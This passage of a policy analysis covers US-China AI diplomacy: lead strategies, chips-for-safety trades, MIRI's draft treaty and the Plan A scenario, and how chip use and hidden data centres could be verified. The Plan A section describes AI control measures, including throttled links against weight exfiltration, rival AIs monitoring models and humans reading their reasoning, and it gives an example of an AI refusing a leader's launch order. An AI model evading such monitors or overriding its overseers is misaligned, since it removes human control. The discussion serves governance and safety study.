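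The Cold War provides evidence on both sides. In 1963 the United States had several times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union and still signed the test ban. But the superpowers capped their long-range missiles only in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. A country that is far ahead may agree to rules that barely constrain it and put off rules that would keep it from extending its lead.

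It is also unclear how large a lead would be enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, describes asking people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead before any slowdown how big it should be. No one had a clear answer. Qian thinks anxiety keeps changing the target. When the lead in models holds steady, people start to worry that China's electricity, engineers or data will bring a sudden surge. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power is little help without advanced chips. If Qian is right, "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against slowing down.

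McGuire does name a figure, but he ties the timing of negotiations to Beijing's beliefs, which are as hard to measure as Washington's anxiety. Those beliefs also may not change as he expects. Beijing has tended to regulate AI less when it felt behind, and in the race model of Roussel and colleagues, the country that is behind is harder to persuade to pause.

The lead also has a second use, which competes with the first. The Institute for Progress recommends extending it to gain "more time and leverage". Amodei mainly wants the time, so that American companies can slow down for safety without being overtaken, while McGuire wants the leverage. Slowing down would reduce that leverage. If American companies use up a year of an 18-month lead by moving more carefully, the diplomats will negotiate with a six-month lead, which is shorter than the one McGuire thought inadequate in May.

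McGuire's essay contains the best answer to the worry that a large lead would make the United States complacent. However far ahead the United States gets, a terrorist could still use a Chinese model to design a pathogen, so Washington would still have reason to want limits on Chinese models and might accept modest limits on its own in exchange. This argument works for misuse, but it gives a confident leader much less reason to restrain its own race towards superintelligence.

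### Trading chips for safety

The opposite strategy is a "chips for safety" deal, which Singer defines as the United States easing its controls on advanced chips in return for Chinese commitments to stronger safety measures. Singer, who favours dialogue, writes that Washington should reject the idea in 2026 "just as it was rejected in 2024".

Opponents of the trade disagree about much else. It is the first of the options McGuire rejects, on the strategic ground that the United States would give China the means to catch up in return for a promise. The trade also conflicts with Sheehan's advice to walk away from a dialogue that Beijing makes conditional on chips, and with MacCarthy and Schonander's wish to keep safety separate from export controls.

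The timing of such an exchange also favours China, because Beijing could break a promise about testing after Washington had delivered chips it could not take back. Renting out computing power would be safer for the United States, since an American provider can cut off a customer, but Beijing objected to the H200 because it did not want to depend on a supply that Washington controlled.

Mallaby comes closest to defending the trade. He would not give up the controls unilaterally, and would keep them while the two sides talk. But he told The Wire China that it would be "a trade worth considering" to remove or loosen them if that secured an agreement to keep dangerous models from criminals, since the controls have gained only a few months. Under the agreement he has in mind, both governments would review models before release, and the weights of the most powerful models would no longer be published.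 He thinks other countries would have to follow because none has an independent supply of the technology.

His evidence about China is limited, as he admits. He relies on about 30 conversations, mostly with academics and company staff, and his translator warned him that the Communist Party had little interest in anything except going faster. The case for the trade has also weakened since he made it. In May he worried that Beijing might restrict dangerous models at home while letting their weights spread abroad. The export rules that Beijing drafted in October suggest otherwise, and Washington did not have to offer anything in return for them.

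The United States would probably also have to offer more for an agreement now. Chinese companies hardly bought any H200s when Washington offered them, so chips of that class no longer look like much of an inducement. Beijing would be more likely to ask for Nvidia's best processors, high-bandwidth memory or the machines to make its own chips, and those exports would do the most to close the gap.

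## What would a treaty to halt or slow advanced AI contain?

A deal that traded chips for safety testing would still leave both countries free to build superintelligence. Two American groups have worked out in detail how the United States and China could together stop or postpone its development. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose leaders expect superintelligence built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction, published a draft treaty in November 2025. The treaty would stop AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called Plan A, in which the two countries keep building stronger AI under joint supervision and do not reach superintelligence until 2040.

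### MIRI's draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a treaty of fifteen articles. In the first, each party promises not to develop superintelligence and to stop anyone on its territory from doing so. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that ability, so a further clause counts any training run that breaks the treaty's limits without permission as an attempt to build superintelligence. Inspectors would count the computing operations used in training instead of judging how capable a model might become. Washington and Beijing would then avoid the argument over definitions that could arise from their September texts.

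| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report and no approval |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | The developer submits its code, data and estimated FLOP in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve, and the developer may use only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | A ban, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine, self-driving cars and safety tests |
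| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | A ban |

The last rule deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and the weights of many were public. Nobody can recall public weights, but governments could stop anyone from improving those models much. People could keep using existing models, including those behind services such as ChatGPT.

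Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place or one network would have to keep them in a registered facility open to inspectors. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. Owners would still own their chips, although those with small clusters might have to move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely. Factories could keep making AI chips under monitoring, but the treaty's governing council could cap yearly output to prevent any country from stockpiling.

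The treaty would also restrict research on methods that make general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, on ways to train a model across many small sites, and on better AI chips. A technical body would decide which of this research governments must monitor and which they must ban. Nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research, but work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal. MIRI's main precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about making nuclear weapons is secret by default in the United States, even if a private citizen works it out. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that is compatible with free speech.

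The Executive Council that governs the treaty would at first include only the United States and China, and would act by consensus. If one government suspected another of cheating, it could ask for an explanation within five days, and the Council could then order more monitoring, make the offender give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any party with credible evidence of a superintelligence project could take "protective actions", including cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. It would have to state publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and the other parties would promise not to retaliate.

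If Washington accused Beijing, the consensus rule would prevent the Council from ruling against Beijing, or sending inspectors to a suspected site, without Beijing's agreement. Protective actions need no vote, so enforcement between the two superpowers would depend on the threat of sabotage. This is close to MAIM, the deterrence scheme that MIRI has criticised for lacking a clear line, although the draft does set one, at training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Even so, China would probably break its promise not to retaliate if a missile struck one of its data centres.

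A country could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but only after it had handed over or disabled its registered chips and its chipmaking equipment. MIRI found little precedent for such a condition. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions, and the United States or China would be much harder to coerce.

The treaty has no end date. MIRI suggests that the halt could end after years of research had solved problems in alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Experts would also have to agree that the methods would work on superintelligence, and a cautious, internationally monitored project would have to be ready to build it. The articles do not make these conditions binding. Because the Council can amend the treaty only by consensus, the halt would last until both Washington and Beijing wanted to end it.

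### Why 16 chips and 10^24 FLOP?

The ceiling on training and the limit on unregistered chips depend on each other. An H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 operations a second in a compact number format that developers use for training. MIRI assumes that the chip does useful work half the time, which leaves about 10^15. For 16 chips, the times are:

10^22 ÷ (16 × 10^15) = 625,000 seconds, or about a week

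10^24 ÷ (16 × 10^15) = 62.5 million seconds, or about two years

The owner of the largest cluster that does not have to be registered could reach the reporting threshold in a week. MIRI accepts this because models trained at that scale with 2025 methods seemed harmless. A forbidden training run would take the same owner two years, but it would take 12 days with 1,000 chips and less than three hours with 100,000, so large sites need constant supervision.

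MIRI thinks the chip limit might need to be lowered to eight H100s. But 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a limit of 16 would affect very few private individuals, and smaller clusters are harder to find.

The cap on further training of existing models is much harder to enforce. Sixteen chips can reach the 10^23 FLOP limit in about 73 days, so someone could download a strong open-weight model and break the cap using hardware that nobody had to register.

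The ceiling is low by current standards. DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much computation as the treaty would allow, and the largest Chinese model so far took about 20 times as much. Earlier treaties have also set limits below existing levels. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, made the great powers scrap dozens of large warships. MIRI wants a wide safety margin because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, and because better algorithms will make models more capable for the same amount of computation.

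They could use it up quickly. MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls each year to a third of what it was the year before. The table shows what would happen to the limits if that continued.

| Years of progress | Time for 16 H100s to match a 10^24 FLOP run of today | Number of H100s that would need two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 years | 16 |
| 1 | 8 months | 5 |
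| 2 | 81 days | 2 |
| 3 | 27 days | Less than 1 |
| 4 | 9 days | Less than 1 |

To keep the original protection, governments would have to register single chips after about two and a half years, and eventually ordinary home computers. MIRI doubts that this is possible and considers it wrong in any case. The legal limit on training runs would also weaken, since after a little over four years a run at the limit could produce a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today.

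The treaty restricts research because better algorithms reduce the computation needed to train a model. If the restrictions halved the pace of progress, single chips would become a problem after about five years instead of two and a half. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of normal progress. The technical body would test the models that developers train legally, so that it could notice such changes and lower the limits.

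Some evidence suggests that compute limits would last longer than the table implies. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments that compared the transformer with an older design, the LSTM. Switching to the transformer was equivalent to using about six times more compute in runs of about 10^15 FLOP, and 28 times more in runs of about 10^17 FLOP. If many improvements help mainly in large runs, someone with 16 chips would gain less from them than a big laboratory. But these experiments were millions of times smaller than the runs the treaty would ban, so the pattern may not hold at that scale.

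The limits also cover only training. A developer can get better results from an existing model by using more compute to run it, and the *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* warns that a rapid shift toward this could undermine rules based on training thresholds. MIRI's draft assumed, as of August 2025, that running existing models could not do much to advance superintelligence, and warned that governments would need more intrusive controls if that changed. Anthropic announced Mythos eight months later, so a halt that began now would also have to restrict how people used existing models.

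### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) recommends Plan A but does not predict it. It forecasts superintelligence in 2030 if there is no agreement. The plan is a year-by-year story with technical supplements, so it has no treaty articles. In the story, the American government makes only good decisions, while China and everyone else act in their own interests. *AI 2040 Plan A thread*, a forum discussion, lists six authors, including Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and Ryan Greenblatt. Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the transition should take perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

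Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write the scenario, explains its terms in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Together with an unofficial summary, *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, this gives the following sequence:

1. In about 2029 the two countries declare their chips, and the world stops training new models while they negotiate.
2. They take joint control of the supply of new chips and move nearly all existing ones into data centres that both can audit.
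3. In the early 2030s companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba resume training under a ceiling on capability. Both governments raise it at the same time and by the same amount, and people everywhere can use the resulting models.
4. In the mid-2030s they pause when AI is about as capable as the greatest human geniuses, and put billions of these AIs to work on alignment.
5. In about 2040, once people are confident that the AIs are aligned, governments hand them the final say over a few vital matters. Superintelligence comes after that.

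The fourth step relies mainly on what researchers call control, which means arranging things so that even an untrustworthy AI cannot do much harm. The data centres' connections to the outside would be so slow that copying out a model's weights would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries would watch for suspicious behaviour, and human staff would read the models' written reasoning. Alexander accepts that these measures would not contain a superintelligence, so the plan stops short of building one.

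The fifth step, the handover, conflicts with the two governments' 2024 Lima statement on human control of nuclear weapons. Alexander's example is an aligned AI that controls nuclear missiles and refuses a leader's order to launch them for no reason, which might prevent a war. The first four steps don't depend on the fifth, so negotiators could leave it out.

Plan A also relies on "total research transparency". Leading AI companies would have to publish their algorithms and give outsiders access to their models. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes this as the main way countries would settle on rules, since each could see what the others were doing, object to it and perhaps agree on a ban. The companies would keep the weights of their best models private, because a secret project could use them to start recursive self-improvement and terrorists could remove the safeguards.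 China would have to stop publishing the weights of its best models, although the export rules it drafted in October 2026 already move in that direction.

### Halting or slowing

| | MIRI's draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Training stronger general models | Stops until both countries agree to resume | Stops briefly, resumes under a rising ceiling, then pauses again in the mid-2030s |
| New chips | Replacements and modest growth | A large building programme |
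| New training methods | Illegal in larger runs until the technical body approves them | Legal until the countries agree to ban them |
| Publishing advances in algorithms | Illegal if the research is on the banned list | Compulsory for leading companies |
| Who decides when to go further | The United States and China, by consensus | The two countries together, with no written procedure |

The plans are more alike than the table suggests. Plan A begins with a halt and treats a longer one, called Plan S, as a serious option. Its preferred version of Plan S would also let development resume after several years. Plan A differs from MIRI's plan mainly on whether to build stronger AI while the treaty is in force.

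Alexander gives several reasons against stopping indefinitely. Treaties end, as the START agreements limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons did in 2026 after about three decades. If an AI treaty collapsed after a long halt, the race would resume with the safety problem unsolved. A country might also hide a small share of its chips, and the longer everyone else waited, the closer its secret project would come to superintelligence. Chips and algorithms would keep improving until a university could train a dangerous model, and inspectors could no longer enforce the treaty. A long delay would also leave people exposed to nuclear war and pandemics that AI might help prevent.

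The danger of collapse is the strongest of these reasons, but it also counts against Plan A. If the treaty collapsed after more data centres had been built, the race that followed would start with far more compute. Tom Davidson, who raised this objection, calls it the "dry tinder" problem. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* answers it with a scheme called Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, so that each country's chips were within easy reach of its rival's forces. If the treaty ended, each country would try to seize the other's chips, and the owners would destroy them first.

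Larsen's plan depends on a government destroying assets worth trillions of dollars in the middle of a crisis. Larsen concedes that the building programme makes sense only if hidden projects are a serious danger, verification works and the owners would destroy their chips. The last condition looks the least likely to be met. MIRI's draft would keep existing chips, so the race would resume quickly if the treaty failed. MIRI considered requiring their destruction, which might force a country that broke the treaty to spend a decade or more rebuilding, but decided that monitoring would be enough and that the chips were too useful to lose.

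MIRI argues for a long halt because it thinks alignment is difficult. Early human-level AIs may be unable to solve the problem, and more capable ones may be too dangerous to use for it. Nate Soares of MIRI, quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, thinks people working with AIs on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers and press ahead. But he also thinks Plan A might produce enough evidence of danger to persuade world leaders to shut development down. Plan A accepts that its choice depends on these judgements, and would favour a shutdown if the treaty were likely to last and stronger AI were unlikely to help much with safety research.

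*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* puts the chance of a great future at 95 percent if governments carry out the plan well for ten years, though this figure is the author's personal judgement. The author thinks a uniform cap on compute would do much worse because it would hold back safety research along with everything else. MIRI's draft allows exceptions for safety tests, so it isn't quite a uniform cap.

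One participant in a discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement proposes a compromise called Plan A*. Governments would heavily restrict the supply of chips but not try to stop algorithmic progress. The participant thinks this could buy 15 to 30 years in many cases. The plan would avoid most of the dry tinder and would not need MIRI's controls on what researchers may publish. The main reason to doubt it is the threefold yearly gain from algorithms shown in the table above, unless a shortage of chips also slowed the discovery of new algorithms.

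In the same discussion, a reader argued that most progress in AI has come from researchers freely sharing their ideas, and that governments should restrict this sharing. Kokotajlo replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe. Another participant said that neither secrecy nor openness would keep an agreement stable after the discovery of a very efficient algorithm. If only Washington and Beijing knew of it, either could run it in secret, and if everyone knew of it, other governments and private groups could use it too.

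Deciding when to resume development is a further problem. Under MIRI's rule, nothing changes without consensus, so if Washington wanted to raise the ceiling and Beijing didn't, the ceiling would stay where it was. Either government could then prolong the halt for reasons unrelated to safety. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has no decision procedures at all and is therefore only half a deal. This gap is serious because the plan requires the two governments to make such decisions repeatedly.

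### Would either government sign?

MIRI acknowledges that the political will for its treaty doesn't exist, and proposes reaching the treaty in stages. In the first stage, the two leaders would promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other vital systems. The second would add secure channels between officials, yearly confidential lists of powerful AI systems and their data centres, and advance notice of major training runs. Binding limits would come only in the third. The incident channel that the governments agreed to create in September 2026 resembles one item from the second stage, but they have agreed to very little of the rest.

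Greenblatt and his co-authors on Plan A are no more confident. He says that it "isn't likely to happen", though he thinks it is worth pushing for and that even a poor version would help. They expect the leading AI companies to oppose it. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a deal designed to work without trust would still require some. Each side would have to trust the other to declare its chips honestly at the start and not to use inspections for spying, and both would have to trust the bodies that settle disputes. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement asks why an American government that believed in superintelligence would leave it to private companies when it could take them over. Nationalised laboratories would probably be harder to open to Chinese auditors.

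Mowshowitz, who doesn't endorse Plan A as written but wants people to take it seriously, replies that politics can change quickly. In January 2020, few people would have predicted that governments would soon close most businesses and hand out trillions of dollars. This shows that frightened governments will accept huge costs, but those measures were mostly national and temporary, while a treaty would need two rivals to stay frightened for years.

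Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggests that people who disagree about superintelligence could agree now on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25 percent, that would make everyone more open to a slowdown. Sceptics could accept this because they expect the signs never to appear. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone would keep the agreement, since AI has already passed many supposed red lines with little reaction.

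### Power, lost benefits and the lead

The writer Ramez Naam believes that Plan A is meant to avoid authoritarianism but would produce it. He thinks restricting chips and monitoring research would violate at least the spirit of the constitutional protections for free speech and privacy. This objection applies more strongly to MIRI's draft, which would let American and Chinese officials interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations.

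MIRI replies that the present course is worse, because it could leave a superintelligence under the control of one to ten people. That is a good answer for people who expect superintelligence soon, but others would see the treaty as creating surveillance powers to prevent something that was not going to happen. Buterin, who isn't sure which group is right, credits Plan A with spreading power more widely than most proposals. Under its scheme for destroying chips, any one of a few governments could stop everyone's AI, but none could stop only its enemies' AI.

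How much benefit a treaty would give up depends on the same disagreement. MIRI concedes that its treaty would give up the useful abilities of stronger models, though existing models and specialised systems would remain. Alexander claims that Plan A would give up almost nothing. In its scenario, genius-level AI produces cancer cures by 2035, and the American government pays every citizen a dividend that starts at $25,000 a year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035. Even Mowshowitz finds the economic forecasts too optimistic. A reader of Astral Codex Ten wishes Plan A said more about what to do if recursive self-improvement stalls. Mowshowitz agrees that adopting such a disruptive plan would be a very large mistake if superintelligence were not coming before 2050.

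The American lead is a problem for both plans. Under MIRI's draft, American companies would keep the best existing models, because no party could use another's models without the owner's consent. China could not surpass them through training, because its own largest model already exceeds the treaty's training ceiling. It would remain behind for now, though it could still learn from the American models through distillation, which needs little compute and might fit under the cap on further training. The United States, meanwhile, could no longer use its much larger stock of chips to train better models, which is its best means of staying ahead. MIRI acknowledges that the treaty would cede the American technological lead.

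Plan A would share the gains more evenly, since American companies would publish their algorithms and both governments would raise the limit on AI development together. Alexander thinks Beijing would agree because it is losing the race and would do better with an enforced tie. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog writes that the United States would give up part of its lead to gain several years of alignment research, expecting China to cheat a little and eventually leave.

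Two critics quoted by Mowshowitz think that China would accept equality but never a permanent second place, while Washington would insist on staying ahead. Mowshowitz grants that if they are right, the two countries probably could not agree on terms, because even a cooperative American government could not accept equality without getting a great deal in return. Plan A partly shares McGuire's view of what would bring Beijing to an agreement. It expects China to sign in 2029 because China will be well behind by then and will expect the gap in computing power to widen. If China had caught up by 2029, it would have less reason to accept equality.

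## Could either side detect cheating?

Both treaty plans need the United States and China to keep track of each other's AI chips. McGuire wrote in May 2026 that any AI safety agreement with China would be "impossible to verify", but didn't explain why. Researchers have worked publicly on verification for years. In 2023, for example, Yonadav Shavit proposed checking training runs by monitoring the chips they run on.

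An inspecting government would need to count the chips that factories make and sell, find out where they are, learn what their owners use them for, and look for undeclared data centres. A cheat has to beat only one of these checks. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a sensible cheat will pick the easiest one, so the system is about as good as its weakest part.

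### Counting the chips

New chips are the easiest to count because so few companies can make them. TSMC dominates manufacturing, three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make almost all high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) proposes that inspectors follow every new AI chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. Production would stop at any factory that inspectors couldn't track. Koopmanschap and Barten think a factory for frontier chips would be too large and complex to build secretly today. China would have to let inspectors into its chip factories, and nobody has yet tried such an arrangement.

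Chips that companies already own are harder to count. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and attributes another 1.1 million to China. The rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million to remain unaccounted for after further work. If each is roughly equivalent to an H100, together they would have about as much computing power as Colossus 2, the world's largest data centre.

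Some of the missing chips are probably in China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of those 660,000, and the rest is an estimate of undetected smuggling.

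Trade records show how restricted chips reach China better than they show how many do. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group, combined Chinese government records with Southeast Asian trade data and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, which would buy fewer than 500 H100s at $30,000 each.

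### Finding out where they are

American export officials already face the problem of locating chips after a sale. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) assesses methods that could be working within about a year.

| Method | What inspectors do | How an owner could cheat | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site visit | Match the serial numbers on the racks with sales records | Install dummy servers or copy serial numbers | In use |
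| Live video | Watch through fixed cameras, or direct staff who carry one | Send AI-generated video | The equipment exists |
| Random return | Ask for particular chips within 24 to 48 hours, at an embassy for example | Put the right serial number on the wrong chip | Not in use, and needs a register of chips |
| Response time | Send a message to the chip and time its signed reply | Use a fast private line, take over the server or steal the chip's key | Prototype |

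Smugglers have already fooled site inspections. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle servers to China. Prosecutors allege that the men replaced the missing servers with non-working replicas that carried Super Micro's labels and serial numbers, and that one posed as a law-firm assistant during an inspection. Gregory Allen told Congress of smugglers who heard that an inspection was coming and copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China. A better check is to switch on a chip and have it produce a digital signature with the secret key stored inside it.

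It would take few inspectors to check for diverted chips by asking buyers to return a random sample. If a buyer has diverted a tenth of its chips, a request for 30 chosen at random has a 96 percent chance of including at least one missing chip. If the buyer has diverted only 1 percent, inspectors need to request about 300 for a similar chance. Returning chips wouldn't disrupt a data centre much, since operators already replace faulty ones. In one study of 1,056 Nvidia chips, staff replaced about 0.45 percent a year.

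A chip's response time puts an upper limit on its distance from a server, because light travels only about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it must be within 500 kilometres, since the signal has to go there and back. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds. But ordinary internet traffic takes longer than the minimum, so inspectors have to allow some slack, which a smuggler with a fast private line could use to make a distant chip look closer. The method also can't detect chips in crates or warehouses, because chips have to be running to reply.

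Researchers have built a rough version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own, reportedly starting with its newer Blackwell chips. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026.

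These tools let an American seller monitor a foreign buyer, but a treaty would need tools that let each side monitor the other. Beijing would not trust Nvidia's servers to monitor Nvidia chips in Texas, and Washington would not trust Huawei to report on its own chips. The two governments would need servers and chip keys that both could trust.

### Learning what the chips are doing

Owners would have to declare how they use their chips, but companies' own reports can't replace outside checks, according to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Suppose a Chinese company says that it used a large data centre for a month to simulate the weather. Baker and colleagues describe several ways to test such a claim:

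- Inspectors could repeat random pieces of the declared work on chips they trust, and see whether they get nearly the same result. A cheat might invent records of work that never happened, so the inspectors would need further tests to catch that.
- Sensors could measure how much power the chips draw. If the chips use more than the declared work needs, or the work seems to run oddly slowly, the company may be doing something else as well.
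- Devices on the cables between chips could record samples of the traffic. Large training runs make thousands of chips exchange data, so an undeclared run should leave traces. To capture all the traffic, though, manufacturers would have to redesign equipment that sits next to the chips or in the same package.
- The chips could sign a record of the code and data they used. This would give the most precise evidence, but only if nobody could tamper with the chip.

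Power sensors work best when small violations don't matter. The site with 100,000 H100s in the earlier example could do at most about 7.8 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. If the sensors miss 1 percent of that, the owner could hide a training run nearly eight times the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty. The same error would matter much less under a rule that covered only the largest runs.

The security features in today's chips probably would not stop a government. In 2020, researchers, including a graduate student with a laptop, broke a certified Intel security module. Intel reported that in 2024 alone, people found 55 flaws in the technology that it and AMD use to protect data during processing. Each side would also have to trust chips that the other side's companies designed. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw, and replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

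Some of the technology already exists. Several chip designers, including Nvidia and Huawei, have built or announced features that let two parties run an agreed program without seeing each other's secrets. Britain's AI Security Institute has used such features in a pilot with Anthropic to run confidential safety tests. Both organisations wanted the pilot to succeed, so it is weak evidence that the features would withstand a government trying to cheat.

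Estimates of how long the rest would take differ. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that the monitoring equipment for Plan A would take one or two years to get ready. He has recommended grants to organisations building it, so he knows the field but is hardly neutral. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo estimates that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion, plus perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent of the cost of each new data centre. The team's list of further work for *Plan A* includes equipment that would let data centres run existing models but not train new ones, and some of this work has begun. Baker and colleagues give no date, but they warn that a cheat could probably get around both the chip features and the external devices until engineers make substantial progress, and that precise monitoring might need millions of devices.

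A ban on research, such as the one in MIRI's draft, is harder to check than a limit on training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes two checks that depend on monitoring most of the world's chips. Inspectors would review training runs for forbidden methods, and software would scan what people ask AI systems and what the systems produce. The second check would put everyone's conversations with AI through a government-mandated filter. Neither would catch someone working out a better algorithm on a whiteboard, so MIRI's draft also relies on interviews and whistleblowers.

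### Finding what nobody declared

Koopmanschap and Barten consider hidden data centres the system's biggest weakness, because the other checks only cover chips that inspectors know about. Baker's team lists places where people might look for hidden sites.

Satellites can find a large data centre without anyone's permission. One with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and turns nearly all of it into heat, so it needs cooling towers or big chillers, which look odd on a building of only about 2,000 square metres. The researcher Joshua Clymer wrote a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size.

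Smaller data centres are harder to spot because they look ordinary. One with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a hotel, and 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container. Small sites are also harder to spot in electricity records, which a foreign inspector could see only with the power company's cooperation. The world probably has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above a tenth of a megawatt.

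A government could also hide a large site, perhaps underground or inside a factory that already uses a lot of power. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but nobody could completely rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. They note that the 10,000 figure rests on a single public study and that intelligence agencies may do better. Public satellite images are already useful for known sites, such as Huawei's at Horinger, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats them as a way to check incomplete public information.

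People who work on a secret AI project may reveal it even if its buildings go unnoticed. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting its partners at Microsoft, and Google listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. Both lists probably leave out some of the people who built and maintained the data centres. A treaty could give workers a confidential way to report violations and let inspectors interview them. Governments would also keep spying. Unlike the technical methods, these three need little new equipment, so they could start almost at once.

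It is hard to say how well whistleblowing would work in China. An engineer who told American inspectors about a secret military project would be taking an enormous risk, and the government could choose a small, loyal team and watch it closely. Automation may also reduce the number of people who need to know about the project. Baker and colleagues suggest training AI systems that do engineering work to report violations, although a government that was cheating could leave that training out.

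Several weak detection methods can be strong in combination. If satellites, power records and informants each had a 30 percent chance of exposing a site, and their failures were unrelated, the chance that at least one would expose it would be 66 percent. In practice the failures would be related, since one competent security service can obstruct informants, interviews and foreign spies at once. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) adds to these methods a register of chip locations, tamper-proof cameras and short-notice inspections of suspicious sites. It also considers how certain an inspector needs to be. In the race game described earlier, even a modest chance of detection could deter cheating.

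### A secret project with half a million chips

Plan A considers what might happen if some chips stayed hidden. Alexander writes that it projects 98.5 percent of existing chips would be traced. In one branch of its scenario, China runs a secret project on about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25 percent of the roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. About half of the world's chips are doing AI research, so the project has about 0.5 percent as much computing power as everyone else's research.

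Half a million chips, each doing about 10^15 useful operations a second, could still do 4.3 × 10^25 operations in a day, about twice what it took to train the largest Chinese model so far. They could pass MIRI's training ceiling in 33 minutes. They could also run many copies of an existing model to write software or attack computer networks. An agreement meant to deny a rival these abilities would therefore fail if this project went undetected.

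The secret project would find it much harder to reach superintelligence first. One reader of the scenario objected that open research was only about a year from superintelligence when the deal began, so a secret project should finish within a decade. But if research moved in proportion to computing power, the project would need 200 years to do what everyone else does in one. It would go faster than that because it could use other people's discoveries, which leading companies have to publish under Plan A.

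Better algorithms let the project do more with the same chips. The table shows how long it would be before the hidden chips could do as much as the 100 million research chips could when the deal began. It assumes that the computation needed for a given level of ability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, as in the estimate that MIRI uses, and that the project learns every improvement.

| Assumption | Time to catch up with the starting point |
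|---|---|
| Algorithms improve at the present pace | About 5 years |
| Algorithms improve at half the pace | Nearly 10 years |
| Half the pace, plus one early breakthrough that cuts computation sevenfold, as the transformer did | About 6 years |
| Half the pace, and 1.5 million hidden chips | Nearly 8 years |

This calculation is crude because it treats every improvement as useful to a small project, though some may help mainly in very large runs, and it ignores any help the project gets from stronger AI models. It still shows why the scenario in the AI Futures Project's announcement involves trying to hold back algorithms while letting computing power grow, since a secret project can copy a published algorithm but not a data centre.

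The last row comes from the Plan A team's figures. Comments on *Additional research for Plan A* quote an estimate that a competent Chinese effort, starting a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving Washington clear evidence. The middle estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that the chips are found later. The post's author says team members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain very uncertain. He also thinks such projects become much more worrying if the deal starts after AI has largely taken over AI research.

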